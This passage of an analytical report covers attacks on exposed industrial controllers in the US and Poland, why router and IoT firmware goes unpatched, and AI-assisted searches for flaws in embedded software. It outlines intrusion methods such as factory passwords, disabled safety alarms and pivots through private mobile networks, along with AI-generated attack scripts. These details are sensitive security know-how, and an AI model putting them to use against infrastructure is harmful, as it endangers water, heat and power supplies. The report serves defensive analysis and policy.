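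One of the devices helped regulate water pressure for the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers did not lose water. CyberAv3ngers seems to have picked its victims by controller brand, without knowing much about what each controller did. The group also replaced the control programs on some devices, and according to the advisory, its malicious program was still appearing in 2026.

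### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a heat-and-power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. Even losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

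The attackers exploited weaknesses similar to those Mirai had used. Each farm's firewall had a remote login that was open to the internet and required only a password. Behind the firewall, many of the devices still had factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto controllers that linked the farms to the grid operators, which made the controllers restart repeatedly. Some of these controllers could have checked that new firmware came from the maker, but nobody had switched this check on. The farms also hadn't installed the update that closes a known way to bypass the check. At a few sites, the operators' computers had different passwords from the usual one. The attackers tried and failed to guess them, and left those computers undamaged.

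In December the attackers tried to erase computers across the large heat-and-power plant's network, but the plant's security software blocked the attempt. Intruders had explored the network and stolen passwords months earlier, though CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people.

In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed another attack from the same day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Here the attackers did stop machinery: a steam turbine and the equipment that treats the plant's process water. Operators restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Contractors were working on site, so staff at first thought they had caused the stoppage by mistake and reported it only for information. The attackers were on the network for nearly five hours, and staff were already making repairs for more than half of that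 time.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how attackers entered a plant through a PLC that could not be reached from the internet. They started at a wind farm and moved into a private mobile network that the grid operator ran for its equipment. The network was meant to block outsiders, but its settings let any device on it contact any other. There the attackers found the plant's PLC, which still had its factory password. They wrecked the PLC, which is partly why the analysis took more than three months. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, but its surveys found that such settings were common in Poland.

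This complicates the advice in the July 2026 update of the US advisory, which suggests private mobile networks as one way for utilities to isolate controllers. These networks keep out people who scan the internet, but CERT Polska recommends also stopping the devices on them from contacting each other. It advises companies that can't verify a private network's security to treat it as no more trustworthy than the internet.

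Investigators disagree about who was responsible. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* notes that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies Dragos and ESET suggest Sandworm, the military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian power cuts. If CERT Polska is right, this was the first destructive attack publicly tied to the FSB group, according to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. The attackers may also have used AI. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that a language model wrote the core of the program that erased files at the manufacturing company, but the attackers used a different program at the energy sites.

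### The campaign against exposed PLCs since March 2026

Since at least March 2026, an Iran-affiliated group has disrupted PLCs in American government facilities, water systems and energy companies. The joint US advisory on the campaign, published on 7 April and last updated on 22 July, lists products from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens and warns that other brands may be at risk. The group installed the manufacturers' own programming software on rented servers and used it to connect to badly configured controllers on the open internet, which accepted the connections as if they came from the plant's engineer. This required no flaw in the controllers' software, so a fully updated PLC could still have been a victim if it was exposed and poorly configured.

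Once connected, the group copied the controllers' programs, changed or deleted parts of them, and altered the figures on operators' screens. It disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the group left the working program in place and added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. A few victims suffered disruption and lost money. The advisory mentions no injuries or wrecked equipment.

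Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) identifies the attackers as CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the Unitronics attacks, and adds British organisations to the list of targets. It reports that the group has moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. The group prepared extensively for attacks that used a simple method. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), which summarises the same research, reports that the group spent 18 months building up and rotating more than 65 rented servers. It had leased some of them over two years before the government's warning. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, calls this a new campaign, but Unit 42 calls it a sustained one. The internet addresses that the FBI connects with the group go back to January 2025.

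A separate wave of attacks on water utilities began on 27 July. Within three days, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of two older Rockwell controller models, so operators could no longer monitor or control them. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

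CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported that more than 30 systems were affected in Minnesota. CISA later said that more than 100 water systems were attacked nationwide in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. The FBI did not name a perpetrator in its notice. In early August, the security company LevelBlue (2026) treated the July wave and the Iranian campaign as closely related but distinct.

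The attackers did the same thing at many utilities, but the FBI found that the harm depended on whether a PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, what that equipment did, and whether staff could run it by hand. Contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, so an attacker who succeeded at one utility could probably repeat the attack at another.

By August, some attackers were using AI against the same kinds of equipment. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory with four other agencies, warned of AI-generated scripts that were disguised as monitoring tools and aimed at Siemens controllers in the United States. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring and preparing, and reported no damage. They believe that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time such tools require, but give no measurements.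 The scripts relied on published flaws, weak passwords and an existing open-source library, so it's hard to tell how much the AI added.

### What counts of exposed controllers miss

Censys found roughly 134,000 industrial machines on the open internet, more than 40,000 of them in the United States. Not all of them are PLCs, but the July attacks still affected only a small part of what is exposed. Even if 100 water systems had each lost ten controllers, that would be 1,000 devices, or about 2.5% of the American total.

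Strangers contact these devices all the time, but they rarely try to change anything. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that Cato Networks, a network security company, saw more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices from September to November 2025. The requests were aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to write data came from a single machine.

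Counts like this one miss some controllers that attackers can reach. A utility that scans its own known addresses can miss a cellular modem that a contractor installed years ago and nobody recorded. CISA warned that the July attackers were reaching PLCs through such modems. No internet scan would have found the PLC at the smaller Polish heat-and-power plant, because it was on a private network. At the wind farms, a scan would have shown the firewall but not the controllers behind it, which had factory passwords.

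In other respects the counts overstate the danger, because they include devices that only report a reading and controllers whose physical switch blocks changes to the program. A utility would find it more useful to know which of its pumps would stop if someone locked it out of a controller, and whether anyone on duty could run them by hand.

### Disruption and deliberate damage

Locking operators out of an exposed PLC takes little skill. It can cause a flood, but the attacker may not know beforehand whether it will. Causing a particular kind of damage has usually required detailed knowledge of the plant. Help Net Security bases this argument on the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty industrial attacks. Kaspersky's researchers found many modern attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy."

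In one exception from the review, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed the settings of a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the intruder also had to know which settings would ruin the compressors. An older example is fast16, malware from 2005 that quietly corrupted the results of engineering simulations, but only for calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, which suggests that its developers understood weapon design.

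ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, was much less capable. Its developers finished the code that spreads it on USB drives, but not the code meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure. An error in the code that checks whether it has reached a target also makes the program delete itself before it can attack.

Knowledge of the machinery explains only part of the difference between the food plant and ZionSiphon, though Help Net Security attributes all of it to that knowledge. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of an ordinary programming error. Programming errors probably also spoiled Triton and part of the 2016 attack in Ukraine, even though those attackers knew a good deal about their targets. They may have lacked a realistic place to test their code, which Stuxnet's developers reportedly had.

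Attackers can also get some of this knowledge from the controllers themselves. A PLC's program partly describes the plant, because it records which readings lead to which actions and what the limits are. The Iran-affiliated group copied such programs before changing them, and it must have understood at least part of them where it overrode the safe limits and left everything else working. An attacker who could quickly understand an unfamiliar control program would need less experience of the industry, so it matters how much AI contributed to the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility and how well it performs in tests on simulated plants.

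## Why firmware goes unpatched

Weak or missing passwords let attackers into most of the devices described so far. But TuxBot's developer also collected attacks on flaws that had been public for years, and the Polish wind farms had never installed an update that closed a known bypass. Old attacks stay useful only if many devices never get the fix. In May 2026, a group led from Arizona State University presented a study of how often routers and cameras don't get fixes, and how often the makers tell anyone.

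*Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, 2026) examines whether device makers do what is expected of them when someone reports a new flaw. Under the usual procedure, the person who finds the flaw tells the maker privately, waits for a fixed time (commonly 90 days), and then publishes the details. The public accepts the risk of publication because it expects the maker to name every affected product, release a fix for each, and make sure the fixes work before the details come out.

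### 54 attacks on 566 models

Buying hundreds of routers would have cost too much, so the researchers emulated them, using an ordinary computer to imitate enough of each device for its firmware to start. They collected 9,156 firmware versions from Asus, Belkin, D-Link, Linksys, Netgear, Tenda, TP-Link and Trendnet, and got 3,569 of them to run, covering 566 models.

They then gathered 54 attack programs for publicly known flaws. They took 26 from a free toolkit, mostly for flaws from 2010 to 2019, and wrote the other 28 from published reports, choosing only attacks that an average programmer could recreate in less than a day. They ran all 54 against every firmware version.

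In some attacks, the firmware ran a harmless test command, which proved that the attack had worked. More often the software crashed, which is weaker evidence because emulated firmware also crashes when it tries to use hardware that isn't there. The researchers therefore compared the software's behaviour just before each crash with that of firmware known to have the flaw, and discarded the cases that looked different. This cut the number of apparent successes from 3,708 to 2,191.

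One router model can have dozens of firmware versions, so the researchers counted each pair of a model and an attack once, however many versions the attack worked on. They found 467 such pairs on 312 models, or 55% of the models tested. For 422 of the pairs, covering 290 models, the maker had never announced that the model was affected. Of those 290 models, 181 were still vulnerable with their newest firmware installed.

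Using ZoomEye, a search engine for connected devices, Tay and colleagues estimated that 1.04 million units of those 181 models were online (range 0.84 to 1.24 million). The flaws announced by makers covered only about 250,000 devices. Owners who read these announcements therefore learn about the smaller part of the problem, while attackers can try a published attack on any model that looks similar. In Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*, Tay compares reusing an attack this way to watching a lock-picking video and recognising the lock on a neighbour's gate.

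A public vulnerability database listed a flaw in D-Link's DIR-632 router in June 2025, with a link to a working attack. Three months later, D-Link's website had neither a warning nor a fix, and ZoomEye showed more than 150,000 of the routers online.

The study's figures are probably too high. The researchers checked 60 of the 422 undisclosed pairs by hand and confirmed 47, which is 78% (the paper prints 81.7%). If the sample is typical, about 330 of the 422 are genuine. In nine of the 13 failures, the attack crashed another part of the software, so the firmware did have a bug, though a different one. The estimate of 1.04 million devices is less certain than the count of pairs, because a single popular model such as the DIR-632 can account for a seventh of the total. A few mistakes about popular models would therefore change the estimate a lot.

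The researchers didn't attack any real devices. Finding a model online doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the flawed part of its software. Some of the attacks also work only after a login, which the researchers automated in their emulator. A real attacker would need the password, though many owners never change the default.

Other limits make the figures too low. More than 60% of the collected firmware would not run. ZoomEye can't detect devices behind a home router. The 54 attacks are a small sample, given that a search of the public catalogue for "router" returns about 2,400 flaws. None of the 34 TP-Link models proved vulnerable, for example, but only two of the attacks were written for TP-Link products, so the result is weak evidence about the brand's security. The study also leaves out televisions, appliances and industrial controllers.

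### One Netgear flaw, fifteen models

Tay and colleagues traced one flaw from 2017 to see at which stages affected models get missed. Whoever found the flaw had reported it in four versions of a Netgear router, the DGN2200. Netgear agreed that the first version was vulnerable, but said that two of the others were not and that the fourth did not exist. Through its own checks, Netgear found the flaw in six more models. Years later, Tay and colleagues found it in another five that nobody had mentioned.

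That makes 15 models, of which Netgear patched one. It acknowledged the flaw in the six models it had found itself but did not patch them because they had reached end of life. The total includes three versions that Netgear disputed and the researchers could not confirm. Without those, Netgear patched one of 12. The owners of the five unmentioned models were in the worst position, because they could have read Netgear's notice, failed to find their router on it, and reasonably concluded that they didn't need to do anything.

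When makers fix a flaw, they miss some affected models partly because they reuse code across models. The study found the same 2024 flaw in two Asus routers, one past its end of life and one still getting updates. In the two routers' web server programs, 60% of the functions shared more than 95% of their code. The public report named only the older router. Asus kept updating the newer one until December 2024 without removing the flaw, although a fix written for one would probably have worked on the other with little change. Of 41 attacks that worked on an abandoned model, 13 also worked on a supported one.

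Much firmware goes unpatched because the device has reached end of life, meaning its maker no longer supports it. The researchers found about 1.88 million vulnerable devices online that were past end of life, and 60,800 that still had support. Of the 54 cases where makers acknowledged a flaw and fixed it, 47 involved supported models, while 39 of the 53 acknowledged cases left unfixed involved unsupported ones.

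Makers can't blame every unpatched flaw on the end of support. In 139 cases, the attack became public while the maker still supported the model. In 109 of these, the maker has neither announced nor fixed the flaw, and about 850,000 units of the affected models are online. Most of these models are now too old for support. The paper counts the 139 as models in one place and as device-exploit pairs in another, so the exact number of models is uncertain.

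### How an update reaches a device

A router maker usually writes only part of the router's firmware. The Wi-Fi software often comes from the chip supplier. If that software has a flaw, the supplier has to write a fix and give it to the device makers. Each maker then has to build the fix into the firmware of every affected model and test it. An internet provider that hands out the router under its own name may run its own tests before sending the update to its customers. A shop that sold the router normally plays no part in updates and has no list of buyers to warn, so the owner has to find the update unless automatic updates are on.

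Fixes for phones pass through fewer companies. In 2017 a researcher found a serious flaw in Broadcom Wi-Fi chips used in iPhones, Google's Nexus phones and Samsung's Galaxy phones. Apple fixed it in an ordinary iPhone update (CERT-EU, *Security Advisory 2017-008*, 2017). Apple writes the iPhone's operating system and sends updates directly to the phones, so it didn't need another company to pass the fix along. According to the advisory, routers with Broadcom chips might also be affected, but nobody had yet identified any.

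Another Broadcom flaw shows how the longer chain can fail at nearly every step. In October 2026, security researcher Quentin Kaiser disclosed a flaw in Broadcom's software for Wi-Fi Protected Setup, the feature that lets a visitor join a network by pressing a button on the router. Someone within radio range can use the flaw to take over the router without knowing the Wi-Fi password. Kaiser traces the code to at least 2010 in *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers* (2026). He found the flaw in less than a week with help from AI models, but Broadcom already knew about it and had quietly released a patch in 2018.

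Kaiser considers that patch incomplete. Broadcom also advised device makers to switch to a different program, which would have removed the flawed code. Makers of newer routers that run Linux can still switch. Kaiser found no usable fix for an older family of chips, which run a small operating system called eCos. He calls the flaw on those devices a "forever day" because nobody will ever repair it.

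Kaiser demonstrated the attack on routers from three of Belgium's four big internet providers: Proximus, Orange Belgium and VOO. He could not get a suspect router from the fourth, Telenet. Using subscriber figures and model release dates, he estimates, with only medium confidence, that Proximus has 850,000 affected routers in use, VOO 500,000 and Orange 210,000, for a total of 1.56 million, or nearly half of the three providers' subscribers. None of the affected models had received the fix by 15 October 2026.

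No one knows how many routers are affected worldwide. Kaiser writes of millions. TechSpot's *Millions of routers can be hijacked over Wi-Fi* (2026) suggests the low hundreds of millions, based on his list of models. But that list mixes confirmed and unconfirmed entries, and some of the unconfirmed ones come from an automated check, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026). Kaiser knows of no real attacks. An attacker has to be within radio range, so the flaw is a poor way to build a botnet and better suited to spying on a chosen household or office.

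### The missing number

When Kaiser reported the flaw in July 2026, Broadcom replied that a patch existed and that he should tell the makers of any affected devices to contact the company. It had posted a notice for device makers on its customer portal but would not show it to him. It also refused to give the flaw a CVE number, which would identify it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that companies check their products against. TechSpot reports that Broadcom refused because it considered the code obsolete and past its support period.

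Kaiser appealed to the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that helps when researchers and makers can't agree. It closed the case the same day because Broadcom has the authority to assign numbers for its own products and did not want to assign one. So a provider that checked its routers against the catalogue every morning would have found nothing about a flaw its chip supplier had known about for eight years.

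Kaiser also wrote to the providers. Proximus asked for the full report on the day he contacted it and held a call with him four weeks later. Orange Belgium had not answered by mid-August. He gave Broadcom 90 days from his first report and set the same end date for the providers, which left them 79 days. He decided against a longer deadline because in his experience makers and providers use the extra time badly and deliver a partial fix after nine months or more.

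Some readers on a programmers' forum blamed the router makers and internet providers, who had eight years to update. Kaiser answered that the warning probably never reached them because it had no CVE number. He is probably right about many of the companies, but a CVE number would not have produced a fix for the older chips, and the lack of one doesn't explain why makers who saw Broadcom's notice kept using the old program.

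At least one recent router has the fix. Stéphane (2026) reports in *Faille WiFi WPS Bbox*, on a site for customers of the French provider Bouygues Telecom, that the company's Wi-Fi 7 model is protected. The model is new, so it may have shipped with the replacement software. If so, households there got the fix by getting a new router, which is also the only way to fix the older Belgian routers.

### How long each step takes

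The same chain can work reasonably well. Black Duck, a company that tests software, found a different flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi code and reported it on 23 December 2024. It had a working fix to test by 31 January 2025, 39 days later. ASUS needed six more months to confirm updates for all its affected devices, according to Black Duck's *CyRC discovers ASUS TP-Link WLAN vulnerabilities* (2026). Black Duck did not publish until January 2026, more than a year after reporting the flaw. Even in this good case, ASUS took more than four times as long as Broadcom, its chip supplier. If the flaw had been made public after a 90-day deadline, an attacker would have had four months to exploit it before some owners could get an update.

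Internet providers should be the most reliable at patching routers because they can update their customers' devices remotely. Deutsche Telekom did so within days when a variant of Mirai knocked its routers offline. Sky, a British provider, was much slower to fix a flaw that the security firm Pen Test Partners reported in May 2020. It had updated half of the affected routers after a year and 99% by October 2021, 17 months after the report, according to ITPro's *Sky Broadband took almost 18 months to fix serious router flaw*. Pen Test Partners accepted that the Covid lockdowns had made the work harder for part of that time, but still thought Sky had given it too low a priority. Sky's customers had less reason to complain than Deutsche Telekom's because they could still get online.

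Device makers can take much longer. Pixie Dust, an attack on the same push-button setup feature, became public in 2014. NetRise, which sells firmware analysis, later examined 24 devices from six makers that had shipped with vulnerable firmware. Only four got a patch, on average more than nine years after the attack became public, according to TechNadu's *Decade-Old Pixie Dust Exploit Risk Persists in Modern Wireless Firmware, Report Says*. Seven others reached end of life without a patch, and the makers still supported the remaining 13 but had not fixed them.

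NetRise chose devices it had found to be vulnerable, so its figure of four in 24 doesn't show how makers behave in general. But 13 supported products still had a decade-old vulnerability, which is hard to explain by their age. Tom's Hardware's *A wireless device exploit uncovered 11 years ago still hasn't been fixed* adds that some makers' release notes described the fix only as "Fixed some security vulnerability." An owner could not tell from that description whether the fix mattered.

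A published update does not always contain a working fix. D-Link announced a fixed firmware version for its DCS-5009L camera in 2019, but Tay and colleagues could not find it, and the newest firmware they could download still had the flaw. They found only this one case and consider faulty fixes rare. *Switches Zyxel piratés* (Guyot, 2026) reports that owners of Zyxel's GS1900 network switches who had installed an update in June 2026 learned in November that the switches were still vulnerable and needed another update. By then, a data-theft campaign was already targeting the switches.

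### What owners know

Owners come last in the chain and have the least information. *How will vulnerabilities in existing devices be fixed?*, from Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, tells them to check the maker's website or security notices to see whether their device is affected. This is sensible advice for owners who know their device's exact model and know to check. It fails when the maker hasn't listed the model, as with the five Netgear routers, or discloses only some of the model's flaws. TP-Link, for instance, issues notices only for flaws that its own staff rate as critical.

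It is also hard to find out whether a device is still supported. Some makers publish end-of-support dates in a central list, others put them on separate product pages, and some don't publish them at all. Tay and colleagues had to fill gaps from filings with the American communications regulator, volunteer-run wikis and shop listings, which took more effort than any other part of the study. Support for the same model can also end at different times in different countries. D-Link stopped supporting its DIR-825 router in the United States in September 2015 and in Britain four months later, but it still supported the Indian version ten years after that.

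Most people don't check whether their devices are still supported. Arizona State University reports that network equipment often stays in service for six, eight or even ten years, because people see no reason to replace a router that still works. Tay points out that no warning appears when support ends. He suggests replacing routers and cameras every four to five years, about half the time many people keep them.

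The study can't show how many owners install the updates they are offered. About 1.71 million devices online belong to the 290 models with undisclosed flaws, including the 1.04 million that have no fix. For the other 670,000, the attacks failed against the model's newest firmware or that firmware could not be tested. Some of those owners may have updated and be safe, but a search engine that identifies a device's model doesn't show which firmware version the device runs.

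### Who pays for an update

A maker is paid once, when it sells the device. It then has to pay for updates for as long as people use the device: engineers who remember the code, test units of each model, and perhaps a support contract with the chip supplier. Most of these costs are the same whether the model sold well or badly, so they are hard to cover for the many models that sold few units.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten years of updates for one camera model cost $600,000. If the maker sells 5 million cameras, the updates cost 12 cents per camera, which would barely affect the price. If it sells 50,000, they cost $12 per camera, three times the $4 profit the maker would otherwise earn on a $40 camera.

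The cost of updates per camera rises as fewer cameras remain in use. If only 5,000 of the 50,000 are still plugged in by the tenth year, that year's updates cost $12 for each remaining camera. The $600,000 total also assumes a slow, steady rate of new flaws, but AI models may now find many more.

Reusing software lowers the cost per camera. If the maker sells 50,000 each of ten such models, all running the same code, it could in theory spread the $600,000 over 500,000 cameras, or $1.20 each. It would still have to test every model, so the real cost would be between $1.20 and $12 per camera. Code reuse can spread a flaw across models, as it did with two Asus routers, but it also makes the flaw cheaper to repair if the maker keeps track of which models share the code.

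The maker could charge $52 for the camera if buyers could tell what they were getting for the extra $12. But on the shelf it looks the same as the $40 camera next to it, and neither box shows how quickly the maker fixed its last security flaw. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay extra for good ones, and careful sellers lose business to careless ones. Partly for this reason, some governments have begun to require makers to state or honour a minimum support period.

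Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because much of the harm falls on strangers. The owner of a hijacked camera may notice only a slower connection, while a website on another continent goes offline. Neither the maker nor the owner pays for that damage, so even a buyer who fully understood the risk might not spend the $12.

In the invented example, updating a camera for ten years costs $12 and replacing it halfway through costs $40, so updates are the cheaper way to keep even the unpopular model safe. But the maker would pay the $12, while the owner pays the $40, which may well go to the maker. This can influence which work the maker does first, even if no one plans it.

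The chip supplier has even less reason to maintain old products, because device makers have already paid for the chips and households have probably never heard of it. An internet provider has more at stake because it handles support calls when routers fail, and it buys enough routers to demand updates in the contract. A $600,000 programme would cost Proximus only 71 cents for each of its 850,000 affected routers. That makes the Belgian case harder to explain by cost alone, and it makes Kaiser's account that the providers had no warning until 2026 more plausible.

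### The makers' side

Tay and colleagues call it infeasible for a company to support everything it has ever sold, and Tom's Hardware calls the expectation unreasonable, since most companies release new products every year. A maker with a limited budget does more good by fixing a router it sold to a million people last year than one from 2012 that most owners have thrown away. The makers in the study mostly followed that order.

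Makers also depend on their suppliers. They may not have the source code for the Wi-Fi software on an old chip, and if the supplier has stopped supporting it, they have no fix to pass on. Updates are also risky. A faulty update can disable a router, leaving the customer with no connection to download the repair. A company might reasonably decide not to patch an old model if the attack is only theoretical and the update has a real chance of cutting off paying customers.

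These arguments justify a limit to support. They do little to justify the lack of a fix for the 13 products in NetRise's sample that were still supported, or the 109 cases in which a maker didn't respond to an attack on a model it still supported. They also don't explain why makers don't say which old models are affected. A list costs far less than a patch, and an owner who finds their router on it can at least unplug the router. Attackers can already try the published attack on old models, so a maker has little reason to fear that the list would guide them.

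Tay and colleagues propose that makers phase out support gradually, as some already do, instead of ending it on a single date. They found that new device-exploit pairs kept appearing quickly after a model's end of life and began to slow only after three or four years. They take this as evidence that a gradual end is much safer. The data support that conclusion less strongly than they suggest, because the study didn't compare companies with different policies and most of its attacks were old, but they do suggest that the first three or four years after end of life matter most. In the invented example, four more years of fixes for the camera that sold 50,000 units would cost the maker $240,000, or $4.80 per unit sold, when the camera no longer brought in any money.

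## AI that finds flaws in embedded software

Device makers already leave many known flaws unfixed, and AI models are now finding more. In November 2026 the security company Forescout published the results of an AI search for flaws in ten TCP/IP stacks, the part of a device's firmware that sends and receives network messages. Many makers license or download a stack instead of writing their own, so an infusion pump, an office printer and a PLC may all contain the same code. The stack processes messages before any password check, so an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in it without logging in.

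The researchers wanted to know what generally available models could do on a small budget, since attackers could try the same thing.

### From 362 findings to 99 flaws

*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system built around Anthropic's Claude models and existing security tools. Conventional scanners first flagged suspicious code. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit that code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the suspected flaw, and researchers could guide it.

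The automated stage produced 362 findings. Removing duplicates left 312 candidates, and testing and review confirmed 99 of them, less than a third. Of the confirmed flaws, 66 were new, and about half of the new ones are rated high or critical in severity.

The automated code inspection cost $935, which Sugue (2026), in *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*, reports as $2.58 per finding. That figure is correct, but it understates the cost per real flaw because it counts all 362 findings, including duplicates and false alarms. Including the tests that ran the software, whose cost is estimated, the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 in total, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw and $18 to $35 per new one.

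Staff time probably cost more than the models did. The automated analysis took about 10 hours. Validation took about 80, or roughly 48 minutes for each confirmed flaw. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, a researcher working all 80 hours would have cost $8,000, bringing the total cost per confirmed flaw to about $100. Some of those hours may have been machine time, which would lower the cost. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice president of research, says AI greatly shortened the experts' work but did not remove the need for them.

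Some of the software was available only in compiled form, which is how makers ship nearly all firmware. Analysing it took twice as long as analysing source code and cost about six times as much, but the source code analysis cost only a few dollars. Keeping source code secret therefore gives a product little protection from this kind of search.

### Nine months against 90 hours

Forescout compares its 90 hours with the nine or so months of manual work that its researchers estimate the job would have taken them without AI (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). They based the estimate on the company's earlier study, *Project Memoria*, which ran for 18 months from 2020 and announced 97 flaws in 14 stacks. Manual code analysis took up roughly half of those 18 months. Other security companies did part of the work, including JSOF, which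 had found 19 of the 97 flaws before Forescout joined in.

One person working full time for nine months puts in about 1,500 hours, which would make the AI system about 17 times as fast. But Forescout had already studied seven of the ten stacks, and its staff used records from earlier investigations to write the 32 rules that defined what the scanners looked for. A team new to the subject would not have had its own records to use.

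The 90 hours also cover only the use of the finished system. Pogorelec notes that the researchers first had to develop the rules, prepare environments to run the software in, and refine the agents' instructions. If this took three months, the first search would have saved a little over five months instead of nearly nine, though the next one could start straight away. The headline comparison is therefore a fair guide to the time a team with a working system would save on a second search, but it overstates what a newcomer would save on the first.

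The system found only 40% of the flaws already known in these stacks, even though its rules drew on past discoveries. If that 40% is the 33 confirmed flaws that were not new, the system missed about 50 of roughly 80 known flaws. A maker that runs such a search and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that its code is safe.

Human experts had also missed a lot, as the 66 new flaws show. At the end of Project Memoria, Forescout wrote that programmers kept making the same mistakes and that it was confident other stacks would yield many more flaws. It published a list of 11 such mistakes for developers to avoid. The AI system was therefore searching where flaws were likely, and other kinds of firmware may yield fewer for the same money. Three of the ten stacks had never been through Forescout's manual analysis. If many of the 66 flaws came from those three, they are weaker evidence of how AI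 compares with a careful human reader.

### Who fixed the earlier flaws

Project Memoria also gives an idea of how device makers respond to such a discovery. Forescout identified 422 that might have used the vulnerable stacks, but only 81 responded publicly. Of these, 41 said they were not affected, 4 were still investigating and 36 confirmed that they were. Ten of the 36 said they would not issue patches and three were still working on them, which leaves 23 that issued them.

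Forescout reports that 5.5% of the 422 companies issued patches. That understates how often affected companies did so, because nobody knows how many of the companies that didn't respond used the stacks at all. Of the companies that confirmed a problem, 64% patched it. The true rate is between the two figures, and probably nearer the lower one if companies that ignore a researcher's questions are also slow to write fixes. Schneider Electric took the longest to publish its patches, at 308 days.

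One of the flaws had a history much like the Broadcom Wi-Fi flaw's. A supplier had fixed it five years earlier without telling anyone. When Forescout published it, device makers discovered that infusion pumps, gas turbines and PLCs were still vulnerable. Silent fixes are an even worse idea if an AI system can search the old code for a few hundred dollars, because device makers may then be the last to learn of the flaw.

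Siemens has found that the 2026 flaws affect products in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON lines, which control heating, ventilation and other building systems. Other makers are still investigating. Siemens can write a fix for its products, but Pogorelec reports that some affected devices are discontinued and have no vendor left to patch them, and the same stacks are used in medical and industrial equipment that is expensive to replace. Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to vendors and maintainers. Some of the other 12 may have gone unreported because nobody maintains the software they are in.

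### Accelerators, supermarket freezers and servers

Other searches in the autumn of 2026 also turned up old flaws quickly. EPICS is free software that laboratories use to run particle accelerators and other large scientific instruments. Cipher, an autonomous research system from the company Causal Security, found four flaws in it in three hours and 49 minutes. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, and an attacker could exploit any of them without logging in. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes these figures from Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company.

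Krell explains that laboratories leave their control systems unchanged for years because rebuilding one means stopping the experiments. Repairing what the AI system found in an afternoon could therefore take years. An attacker would still have to reach the laboratory's control network first, and the AI system did not make that easier.

Roland Lindsey of Finite State, which sells firmware analysis, goes further in the same article, calling the detection of serious flaws "trivial." Forescout's results don't support that. A tool that misses most known flaws and raises two false alarms for every real flaw is very useful, but someone competent still has to check its findings.

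Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, and for an attacker it can be just as useful. In October 2026 attackers targeted equipment from the Danish company Danfoss and disrupted refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, which led to wasted food and heavy losses. Nobody has confirmed how they got in. Earlier that year, the security company Claroty had published research on three flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. After the attacks, it tested how quickly and cheaply an AI agent could reproduce the flaws from limited resources. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) reports that the agent took half an hour to get from the firmware to full control of the device.

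The agent had an advantage, because Claroty already knew that the firmware contained serious flaws. Someone searching an unfamiliar product doesn't know whether there is anything to find or when to give up. But many attackers also start from a public announcement of a flaw, so the Claroty test is realistic for them. If it takes half an hour to turn a published flaw into a working attack, an owner who waits a month for the update is exposed for nearly all of it.

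Anthropic and Google each used AI to find the same flaw in the firmware that starts up servers. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes the flaw, which is in EDK II, an open-source project that underpins most such firmware. Anthropic found it with an internal research model and helped patch it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's AI found it independently. An attacker could use the flaw to get past Secure Boot, a check meant to stop a computer from starting with tampered software.

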